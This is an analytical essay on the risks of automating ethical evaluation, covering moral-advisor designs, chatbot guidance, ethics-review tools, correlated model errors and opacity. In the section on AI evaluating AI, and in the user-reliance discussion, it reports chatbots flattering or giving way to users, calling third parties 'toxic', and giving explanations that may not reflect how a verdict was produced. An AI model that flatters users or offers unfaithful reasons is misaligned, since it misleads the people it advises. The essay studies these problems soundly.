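# Risks of automating ethical evaluation: opacity, loss of human control and intrusive monitoring

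## What it means to automate an ethical evaluation

Ethical evaluation means judging whether an act, a person, a plan or a piece of text is morally acceptable. People do it when they advise a friend, sit on a hospital ethics committee, or decide whether a comment breaks a forum's rules. Automated ethical evaluation means using software to make these judgements or help make them. The software is the *evaluator*, whatever technology it uses, and its output is a *verdict*, which can be a judgement with reasons, a score, a flag or a recommendation. The evaluator judges against a *standard*, which may be written principles, worked examples or somebody's recorded preferences. Most evaluators today are language models, systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that answer in ordinary language.

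### Behaving acceptably and reasoning about ethics

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave et al., 2019) distinguishes two senses of "ethical machine". A machine can behave acceptably, which the paper calls ethical alignment, or it can have a capacity for ethical reasoning. A cash machine behaves acceptably because it pays out only against a valid card and PIN and caps the amount, but it has no capacity for ethical reasoning. The people who chose those rules did that reasoning beforehand.

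A complicated environment doesn't by itself create a need for ethical reasoning. Cave et al. describe an automated factory where the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks onto the floor. Detecting the person may be technically hard, but once the system has done so, it has nothing left to deliberate about. Ethical reasoning becomes useful under what they call moral complexity, where human ethicists can't write down a general and fully specific principle for action and the possible situations are too varied to list in advance. A care robot that reminds patients to take their medicine faces moral complexity because the same reminder can be due care for one patient and undue paternalism for another.

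Ethical reasoning does not guarantee acceptable behaviour, in humans or in machines. A machine can reason correctly from wrong facts, or learn a bad principle from flawed examples. Even an evaluator that judges every message correctly might do harm, because it needs access to everyone's messages.

The distinction reworks the philosopher James Moor's older classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, such as an alarm that warns a pilot when the ground is close. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, but has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well, and the prime example is a normal adult human. Moor's fourth and weakest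 kind is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Evaluators are attempts to build explicit ethical agents, and in 2009 Moor thought a sophisticated agent of this kind was still science fiction.

### The artificial moral advisor

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, a simple early program that gave advice on medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and marked the response they judged right overall. The program then searched for a rule that would reproduce all of those judgements. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one particular ethicist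 would say.

Such disagreement is a standard objection to any project of making people more moral, on the grounds that without agreement about what right action is, the project has no clear goal. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, responded by proposing a "moral AI" that would prompt and advise people according to their own values, partly by monitoring the conditions under which they make decisions.

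*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a system that helps a person decide what is right but leaves the decision to that person. The paper starts from the fairly modest premise that people fall short of standards they already hold. For example, someone who cares about recycling may guess which bin to put an empty cup in because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go.

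Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements in terms of how such an observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can consider them all at once. It is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the disinterest, dispassion and consistency. They have to give up the omniscience because working software must select which facts to gather, which requires a criterion of moral relevance. The user supplies that criterion, so every piece of advice takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". One person's advisor would look for restaurants that avoid intensively farmed meat, while a strict utilitarian's would only calculate expected utilities.

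Few people can state their principles on request, so the advisor could ask questions and work out a set of rules from the answers. It could rank several options by how well they fit those rules. A user who wants to be a good Catholic could pick a version that Catholic experts had programmed. Even advice that seems outrageous can be useful. If the advisor tells a user with utilitarian settings to give away half of their income, the user might decide to give a third instead, or might reject utilitarianism as too demanding.

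One worry is that such an advisor would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu respond with "moral filters", basic constraints that would stop the software from, for instance, advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. A pool of moral experts could help set the filters. This is a sensible fix, but it means that someone other than the user has written part of the standard.

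*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), written seven years later by some of the same people, argues that the earlier designs also wrongly treat a person's values as fixed, when experience keeps changing them and people often can't say what they are. The paper proposes iSAGE, a hypothetical language model that users would tune on their personal writings and records so that it could infer their values from what they have said and done. Other designers proposed a Socratic assistant that would give no answers. *Rage against the authority machines* explains that it would coach users in reasoning instead of doing the reasoning for them.

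Instead of these, the public got general-purpose chatbots, whose standard comes mostly from training and the developer's guidelines. These chatbots also lack a property that Giubilini and Savulescu kept from Firth, which is giving the same advice whenever the facts and criteria are the same. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that a language model can judge one dilemma differently on two occasions and give different reasons each time. Their remedy is an advisor made of several language models that separately propose principles, raise counterarguments and score the considerations on each side. In 500 runs of each of four configurations, spreading the work across models was associated with higher scores for giving reasons and for fitting accepted norms. The system's own models assigned these scores, and no human ethicist checked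 them.

Readers like what chatbots say about ethics. Moor had suggested testing a machine's ethical competence by comparing its justifications with those of good human decision-makers, and Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran something close to that test. They took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the same letters in a similar style. Readers who didn't know the source rated the two sets of advice as about equally useful. When they had to choose between them, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. (The small panel of academics and clergy leaned the same way, at 55.5%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.)

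In a second experiment, 642 people chose whose advice they would want. They chose a human expert 72.6% of the time before seeing any advice, 53.2% when both answers were shown with labels, and 46.3% when both were shown without labels. These results measure how useful advice seems to readers, not whether it is right.

### Who uses evaluators now

Individuals asking for advice are the most visible users. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people were asking what they personally should do. Anthropic sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, but health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of the total. So people don't often present a question as an ethical one, though many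 of the questions about partners and children are surely moral questions.

Surveys measure the share of people who use chatbots for personal matters rather than the share of conversations about them, and the figures vary with the wording of the question. In a May 2026 Elon University poll reported by Newsday, 27% of Americans said they bring personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. Nearly 60% of those users called chatbots very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions. Pew Research Center had asked 5,119 US adults a narrower question in February, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support.

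The figure closest to moral advice comes from a much smaller group. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, asked 121 participants how often they consult a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas. Of these, 45% said at least a few times a week and 12% said never. The participants were keen users (43% used chatbots several times a day), so the share who seek such advice weekly is probably a good deal lower in the general population.

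*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes online discussions in which people describe using a chatbot to step back from their first emotional reaction and think through a dilemma. Other participants doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users were handing over their judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when the subject was relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations the chatbot acted as a moral arbiter, calling a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user what to do about the relationship.

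Institutions use automated evaluators to assess people and cases. The most common form is probably content screening, in which a platform runs posts or messages through a classifier that flags threats, harassment or signs of self-harm. Research ethics review is a newer form. In June 2025 the review board at App State, a university in North Carolina, launched a tool that comments on draft applications for research involving people. Researchers upload a draft and get feedback on inconsistencies, treatment of risk, recruitment plans, possible conflicts of interest and whether the study might be exempt from review. The tool's appeal is easy to see, since over 80% of the applications the board receives each year need some edits.

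The Japanese study *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could reliably extract ethically relevant facts, such as the risks and benefits to participants, from clinical research protocols and consent forms. In clinical ethics, the work still mostly consists of comparing models' judgments with people's. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) examined how far language models agree with people on cases about patient autonomy, which often takes precedence when the principles of medical ethics conflict.

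In the third use, which is the least familiar to outsiders, AI systems evaluate other AI systems. Anthropic's guidance study is an example. It used an automatic classifier to measure how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or gave way to them when it should have disagreed. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. To reduce the rate in later models, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios and had Claude produce two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the answers followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave.

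Anthropic says it used automated graders to protect privacy, since staff would otherwise have had to read the conversations. Staff did check a small subset by hand, with the users' permission, and the company concedes that the graders may have misclassified some conversations.

### Five stages

Giubilini and Savulescu describe an advisor as software that takes in information, models it according to some criteria, performs a task and gives an output. If the moral part of that is split in two, and what happens afterwards is added, the result is a sequence that fits all three uses:

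1. Collect information.
2. Pick out what matters morally.
3. Apply a standard.
4. Give a verdict.
5. Act on it.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should stop lending money to her brother. To get a useful answer, she has to describe his debts, his drinking and what he said at their father's funeral. This first stage intrudes on both siblings, though only she agreed to it. The chatbot also lacks the brother's account. Anthropic found that Claude would sometimes agree outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

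More information would generally improve the advice, so there is pressure at this stage to collect more. The material for iSAGE could include social media activity, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and even recordings of speech. When an institution continuously collects information about people in order to evaluate them, it is *monitoring* them.

The second stage is to determine whether the drinking or the funeral is morally relevant. Cave et al. note that there is usually no general principle for identifying the morally relevant aspects of a situation. In MedEthEx this step was visible during training, because an ethicist rated the four duties by hand. In a language model it happens inside the computation, and the woman sees only the answer. This is where *opacity* begins, meaning that the people affected by a verdict, or responsible for it, can't tell why the evaluator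 reached it.

The next step is to choose a standard, in this case how much siblings owe each other, and this is where she can first lose control. Under the 2017 design, she would have answered that question herself. A chatbot may well apply whatever view it acquired in training, and she may not notice that there was a choice to make. Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, even when the intentions behind it are good.

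The verdict usually comes with reasons, which matter more in ethics than in most other fields. Cave et al. compare two medical systems. One only recommends patients for a particular cancer treatment, and doctors have grounds to trust it without an explanation if fewer people die or fall ill. The other manages every treatment decision in a hospital and has to choose which groups of patients come first. Counting outcomes can't settle whether it chose well, so trust has to rest partly on its reasons. Most ethical verdicts resemble the hospital case. The reasons also have to reflect, at least to some degree, the process that produced the decision. Otherwise they are what Cave et al. call "just-so" stories, so a system can explain itself fluently and still be opaque.

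Control matters most at the last stage, acting on the verdict, when a person can still refuse. *Human oversight* means the arrangements by which people can understand, correct, override or stop an evaluator. With an artificial moral advisor, the woman decides about the loan. Software that takes the step itself, without real-time human input, is called an artificial moral agent (both terms are shortened to AMA). Opinion on building such agents is unsettled. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten recent papers, of which one openly favoured developing them, two opposed it and seven took no side.

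In practice, advising can be hard to distinguish from acting. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude for the exact words of personal messages, apparently sent them as written and came straight back for the next ones. A few later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". Nobody can tell from transcripts how common this is, because they rarely record what a person did after closing the chat.

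## Deciding whether to automate, and how much authority to give

Anyone who builds or commissions an evaluator has to decide whether software should make the judgement and, if so, how much should depend on the verdict. A hospital could use a language model to suggest questions for its ethics committee or to decide which patients get a scarce treatment. Many of the standard objections are strong against the second use but weak against the first, so the same answer for every use is unlikely to be right.

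### The case for automating

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2023) gives seven reasons for handing moral decisions to software, along with the risks of each. He concedes that ethics, unlike logic, probability and game theory, has no precise mathematical framework that people broadly accept, but he thinks the reasons still have some force.

Speed is the simplest reason to automate an ethical decision. If an accident happens just in front of a self-driving car, the car must either brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. Giving control back to an occupant who hasn't been watching the road would do little good. Scale is another reason. No company could have staff decide, person by person, whether to show a sensitive advertisement to millions of users. Conitzer regards the advertising case as safer because staff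 can review a sample of the decisions and correct the system. Nobody can review the car's decision before it takes effect, so there is no built-in limit on how bad the result could be.

Sometimes a moral decision also requires a hard calculation. A kidney exchange takes patients whose willing donors don't match them and looks for swaps between the pairs. Software already does this, since even finding the largest possible number of transplants is computationally hard. But the largest number may not be the right goal. Perhaps the exchange should also consider a patient's age, general health, dependants or even criminal record. The software could propose a few good solutions and let a committee pick one, but Conitzer points out that it would still need a moral criterion to select those few, because the number of feasible solutions grows exponentially.

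The same example shows how automation can force people to make vague principles exact. A committee can agree that dependants matter without saying how much, but whoever writes the objective for a matching program has to choose a numerical weight for them, which other people can then see and dispute.

In some fields, such as drug design, software may predict consequences better than its users can. To choose which new compound to propose, a drug-design system has to weigh the expected benefit against the side effects. Conitzer thinks the risks are significantly higher in such cases if the system can't explain its choice in terms that people understand, because then they can't review it effectively.

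Software can also apply one policy to everyone, though Kim and Ahn pointed out that language models aren't always so consistent. Human decision-makers may favour one patient over another without noticing, and some take bribes. Nobody can bribe a program, and auditors can test it on as many invented cases as they like. People are also poor judges when they are drunk, exhausted or ill, or have a stake in the outcome.

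The remaining reason to automate is to save money. Conitzer imagines a government health hotline that uses AI because it is cheaper, even though callers would do better with a trained person. The AI then has to choose which callers get through to the few human staff. He doesn't dismiss this, because the government could spend the savings on preventive care. Cost probably explains more real deployments than worries about bribery do.

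### The objections

Cave et al. warn that ethical machines can fail and that people can corrupt them. A machine that predicts harm in order to avoid it contains much of what an attacker would need to make it cause harm. They also worry that people may stop feeling responsible for decisions they hand to a machine. Their other concern is what they call moral imperialism. If some moral duties are impossible to reconcile, a machine that one team designs and the whole world uses may spread that team's preferences to people who would have chosen differently.

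Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, worries more about the limited products that companies will sell first than about what a perfect machine might do. He imagines a chief executive buying software that copies her moral convictions and putting a copy in charge of each branch of her business. She gains what he calls moral efficiency, because she can apply her moral code to many more decisions than she could make in person. A human manager might object out of concern for the environment, but the copies never would. Such software would also shift power from people who can't afford it to people who can.

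Herzog's second thought experiment is a "moral calculator" that everyone can afford. He thinks we can't infer from arithmetic calculators that it would free people for harder questions, because humans defined the axioms of arithmetic and anyone can retrace a sum by hand. A moral calculator would cover only part of moral thought, and people who relied on it might stop questioning the part it had settled for them. He names three conditions for this narrowing: the same product spreads on a mass scale, pressure for productivity discourages checking, and use of the product crowds out conversation about everyday dilemmas. He admits that the loss of conversation is speculation. General-purpose chatbots now come close to meeting the first condition.

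The last risk Herzog raises is that people will stop caring about a moral agent's inner life. He argues that if designers test only whether a machine's outputs look right, character and intention may come to seem irrelevant to morality. This is his least well supported claim, because his evidence comes from definitions in the academic literature and not from how the public thinks. He also proposes a moratorium on the practical use of such machines until citizens, politicians and scientists have agreed on regulations.

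Most of these objections become more serious because developers can't check whether a moral verdict was right by counting outcomes. They compare the verdicts with human judgements instead, so they must first decide whose judgements count and which to discard as prejudice. That choice is itself a moral judgement, so a high score shows only that the evaluator's verdicts match the judgements the developers chose. Herzog notes that errors are harder to detect when people disagree about the standard.

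A system trained on past judgements will keep applying them until it is retrained. An evaluator trained on the advice columns of 1955 would have told many married women not to take a job. Developers can retrain a system when norms change, but first they have to notice the change and decide it is an improvement. If most people consult the old version in the meantime, norms may change more slowly.

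### Are these problems new?

A defender of automation can reply that people have all the same defects. Human advisers are biased, usually in ways they can't see. A hospital ethics committee's minutes record its conclusions but seldom each member's reasons, so patients can't tell why it reached its verdict. The members may work for a hospital with money and a reputation at stake. They also have no ground truth to check their verdicts against, and some of them formed their views decades ago. Yet hardly anyone wants to abolish ethics committees, because having no committee would be worse. On this view, called the *parity reply*, software should be judged the same way, by whether it does better or worse than whoever would otherwise make the judgement.

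Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, give it a philosophical basis. They take four objections to the idea of a moral expert and argue that none succeeds, whether the supposed expert is a person or a machine:

- *There are no objective moral facts to be expert in.* Film critics and economists also depend on value judgements, and people still recognise expertise in those fields.
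- *Moral experts disagree.* Doctors and lawyers do too, and the sensible response is to consult more than one.
- *Everyone is already competent in morals.* Even so, some people reason about it better than others.
- *Following an expert gives up one's autonomy.* Choosing an adviser, and choosing whether to follow the advice, are both exercises of autonomy.

Artificial and human advisers are also somewhat alike in how much they influence people. The 2025 paper *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that the chatbot's advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument, and whether the experimenters attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Earlier experiments by Krügel and colleagues had found that artificial advisers influence people about as much as human advisers do. These findings support the parity reply, but they are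 not very reassuring about either kind of adviser.

Herzog accepts that human counsellors may be biased and do wrong, but he is concerned about an adviser that is "identical and mass-employed". I think this is the right objection to make. Replying that humans have the same defect defeats any objection that merely names the defect, but it assumes that the defect does the same damage wherever it occurs. A biased chatbot can mislead millions of people in the same direction, while a biased counsellor misleads only their own clients.

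### One error in a thousand places

Suppose 1,000 hospital ethics committees each have a 10% chance of misjudging a certain kind of case, such as whether a teenager may refuse a blood transfusion, and they err independently. On average, 100 of them will get it wrong. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130.

Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals follow one shared system, which has a 5% chance of misjudging this kind of case. The average number of hospitals in error falls to 50, but in any given case either none of them is wrong (a 95% chance) or all 1,000 are (a 5% chance).

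Judged only by the average error rate, the hospitals should switch, because the shared system is wrong 5% of the time and a single committee 10%. But families would lose the value of a second opinion. A family that disagrees with one hospital can take its case to another, and if the committees are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1% (10% of 10%). With the shared system, the chance stays at 5%, five times as high, because every hospital gives the same answer. Rodríguez-López and Rueda's advice to consult more than one expert works only if the experts can make different mistakes.

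Shared errors are also harder to notice. If 100 committees depart from the other 900, someone may notice the difference and ask why, but when all 1,000 hospitals agree, their agreement looks like evidence that they are right. But correcting a shared system fixes the error at every hospital at once, which is much faster than retraining 100 separate committees.

The example overstates the committees' advantage by assuming that their errors are independent, when real committees read the same guidelines and recruit similar people. If the correlation between any two committees' errors were 0.1, the average would still be 100, but the standard deviation would rise to about 95. The chance that two committees both err would rise from 1% to 1.9%, still well below 5%.

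*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, explains that a shared model's errors are perfectly correlated across institutions, so the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears.

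Buying from several suppliers may not help much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

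Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of that gap is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. They also found that when one model graded others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. This is a reason for caution when using AI systems to evaluate other AI systems.

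These were mostly questions with right answers, and moral dilemmas may be different. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Using several models might therefore preserve more variety in moral advice than it does in factual answers. But models that disagree with each other may still not reflect the range of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements where people largely agreed. Where people were divided, the models didn't reflect the spread of views and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. These results support Herzog's premise that the tools are narrower than the people who use them, but they don't show that using the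 tools has narrowed anyone's thinking.

### Hidden design choices, and who answers for them

A person who consults a friend usually knows something about the friend's religion, politics and grudges, and can discount the advice accordingly. This is much harder with software. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, argue that even a personalised assistant will carry other people's values in ways that no user could fully reconstruct. Designers, their employers and standards bodies all shape it. The software has to list options in some order, and that order can affect what a user chooses. Anyone with an agenda has an incentive to build an assistant that nudges users towards it.

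Some of these value choices look purely technical. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank that uses AI to judge who is creditworthy. The bank may care less about accuracy than about avoiding bad loans, so its designers accept a system that turns away some people who would have repaid, and those applicants see only a refusal. Her other example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Google had added hidden instructions to encourage diversity, and the public learned about them because the results were absurd, but most value choices don't have such obvious effects.

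Herzog expects customers to prefer an advisor that makes them money, so competition could lead developers to build advisors that recommend whatever is most profitable just within the law. Regulators could try to correct biased design by requiring a common moral standard, but he points out that this would spread one framework even more widely, which can add to the problem of uniformity.

An AI system that can't be bribed still depends on the people who build it, as a case in Albania shows. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). In December, Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors had moved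 against eight people, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks.

These are allegations about the officials' conduct, not about any decision Diella made. They still matter to bidders, who have to trust the people who build and maintain Diella even though nobody can bribe Diella itself.

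Another consideration is who answers for a bad verdict. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that deferring to another person may be acceptable partly because that person can be held responsible for the advice. Nobody can punish a program or make it apologise. A government can still name someone to take responsibility, as Albania did. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree in which Rama "assumes responsibility" for Diella's establishment and functioning. That settles whom to blame if the project fails, but it doesn't give a losing bidder anyone who can explain and defend the particular decision, as a human official could at least try to do.

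### Judgements that a particular person owes

Susienka argues that some decisions should stay with people even if software would make them correctly. Her cases involve existing relationships in which one person has duties to another, such as a judge to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that could save them, that person deserves a decision from someone who grasps what it means for their life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". A program can't do this, and a person who only passes on its output doesn't do it either. In her view, subjecting everyone to the same AI court would treat people alike but still fail to recognise them as moral equals.

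She thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her may start to wonder whether the law is right. If software applies it, the judge loses that occasion to question the law.

Susienka's argument has limits. A human judge with a crowded timetable may give a defendant four minutes and little thought, which provides no recognition either. If software made far fewer wrongful convictions, many defendants would gladly give up recognition for accuracy. Susienka also complains that software judges people by statistics about others, but doctors and judges also rely on their experience of similar cases. She does establish that automation involves a loss that no improvement in accuracy removes. She concludes, fairly modestly, that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and that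 the public should debate which ones. Since people can waive many rights, a defendant or patient who preferred the software might be allowed to choose it.

### How much authority to give

Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making moral machines*, defend the development of artificial moral agents but reject blanket arguments on either side. They prefer to ask what sort of system is appropriate in a given context and for a given purpose. One way to do that is to rank systems by how much authority they have, from software that prompts questions to software that gives information, recommends, decides or enforces. Each increase in authority removes a chance for someone to catch a mistake, so it needs a stronger justification.

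**Prompting questions.** Savulescu and Maslen proposed software that would ask, for example, whether an act crosses a line that the user had promised not to cross. Other designs play devil's advocate. The user does the reasoning, and a bad question does little harm, so this role suits subjects on which people disagree deeply. Rodríguez-López and Rueda favour assistants that work through dialogue for much the same reason. Designers still have some influence, because a program that always asks about loyalty but never fairness will push its users in one direction.

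**Giving information.** O'Neill and colleagues describe Flora, who is ordering lunch and wants to do right by animals and the environment. She doesn't know whether fish feel pain or how the restaurant's chickens lived, and she may wrongly believe that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Software could help with all of this without telling her what to eat. The great advantage of giving her facts is that other people can check them against evidence, which they can't do with a verdict, though someone still has to choose which facts to show her.

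A software recommendation helps when there are too many options to consider or too little time, and the person can still refuse it. In practice that safeguard may be weak. People in the ChatGPT experiment followed advice that came with no argument, and Herzog expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rage against the authority machines* also considers the risk that regular reliance leads to moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. And when software draws up the shortlist, as in the kidney exchange, it has made part of the decision before the committee meets. An institution that asks only for recommendations should therefore check how often its staff reject them, because if they almost never do, the software is in effect making the decisions.

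Letting software make the decision is easiest to justify when people can't act in time or when there are too many small decisions for them to make. Conitzer recommends reviewing a sample of the decisions, and more of them as the stakes rise. Preventing bribery is a more awkward reason to let software decide. An official who can overrule the software at will can be bribed to do so, but if nobody can overrule it, its mistakes stand. Conitzer suggests letting a supermajority of human judges overrule it, which makes both corruption and correcting mistakes harder but still possible. Susienka's argument counts against letting software decide where a judge or doctor owes someone a personal decision.

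**Enforcing** means that the software makes its verdict take effect whether or not the person agrees. Conitzer imagines a program that stops people from sending unwise emails after a night of drinking. It holds back a message that warns a friend about a man the friend has just met. The sender might regret the message in the morning, but might also be right about the man, in which case the delay could hurt the friend. The main argument for a block is that advice would do little for a sender who is too drunk to take it. A block is easier to defend if it is temporary and if another person can quickly look at the message and release it.

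## Making the reasons behind a verdict open to inspection

When software holds back a message and a staff member has a minute to decide whether to release it, she can read the message but may not know why the software stopped it. The software might have detected a threat she missed or flagged a joke by mistake. A sender who wants to appeal has the same difficulty. Critics often say such software should be transparent, but how to make it transparent depends on what hides its reasons.

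### What hides the reasons

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may conceal how its system works. The people affected may lack the expertise to read the code or the statistics even if they get them. And a system that learned from data may be so complex that its own developers can't follow how it gets from an input to an output.

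Disclosure removes secrecy, but it does little for a rejected applicant who can't read code. A plain-language summary can help that applicant only if someone understands the computation well enough to describe it. A developer could publish all of a language model's billions of internal numbers without explaining how it reached a verdict.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, follow Burrell in holding that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. They also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but never will, because it has too many connections to examine or because the developer retrains it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, for instance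 because its internal layers don't correspond to anything people can identify. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Even a complete account of what caused an ethical verdict would not show whether the cause was a good reason for it. Suppose an engineer traces every step by which a hospital's software ranked two patients and finds that the word "smoker" moved one of them eleven places down the list. She now knows the cause, but whether it is a good reason depends on whether smoking should count against someone who needs a bed, and studying the computation won't settle that.

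Outcomes can show that the cancer recommender Cave et al. describe gives good recommendations, but they can't show that their system for setting a whole hospital's priorities chose the right ones. Even if more patients survived, that would count as success only if the hospital was right to aim at the number of survivors rather than, say, years of life gained or fairness to those who had waited longest.

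People affected by an ethical verdict need a *faithful explanation*, which is a stated reason that reflects what actually produced the verdict. That reason must also be defensible. For example, "We ranked you lower because you smoke" could be a faithful explanation and still be a bad reason.

A model's accuracy can be poor evidence of how well it reasons, as a study of legal judgement shows. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the facts of 22 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the Court had found a violation of freedom of expression. The model was right 77% or 82% of the time, depending on its instructions. But the Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. The study also found no clear link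 between how thorough the model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right (the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small).

### Writing the standard down

The most direct remedy is to build the evaluator from explicit rules. If a forum's software removes any post that contains a listed word, users can read the list, see which word led to the removal and argue that it shouldn't be listed. Wood and Rebera note that older, rule-based systems like this are generally transparent.

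Rules don't work in what Cave et al. call moral complexity, because people can't write them. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reports that attempts to turn a principle into a rule tend to produce one so strict that the system behaves mechanically or so loose that it gives no practical guidance. A rule that tells software to be fair has no content until someone picks a definition of fairness, and the paper counts more than six in the literature, some of which exclude each other. For example, a bank that approves the same share of applicants from two groups will generally have to treat equally reliable applicants differently if the groups repay at different rates.

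Language models made another approach possible, because they can apply principles too loosely worded for an ordinary program to follow. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model wrote a response to a harmful request, criticised the response against a written principle, and revised it. The developers trained the model on the revisions, then had a model compare pairs of responses against the principles and used its preferences for further training. The principles fitted on a few pages that outsiders could read.

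The documents have since grown. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the company's reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Publishing a standard lets people object to it before it affects them and lets critics hold the developer to it. A woman who thinks a chatbot has the wrong view of what siblings owe each other can at least look for the passage that might have led to it.

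She can't tell from the document whether that passage had any effect on her answer. A constitution shapes a model's training, but the finished model doesn't execute it line by line like code. Even deciding whether an answer complies can be difficult. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between values and put them to twelve leading models. The models gave significantly different responses to over 70,000 of them. When several models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's spec, they agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted its wording differently.

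However well it is drafted, a standard that leaves room for judgement involves a trade-off. It copes better with unforeseen cases, but it also allows more than one verdict in each, so readers find it harder to show that any particular verdict broke the standard.

### Explanations that the evaluator writes

A chatbot will explain any verdict on request, usually in good prose. But the same system generates the explanation, which may not describe the computation that produced the verdict.

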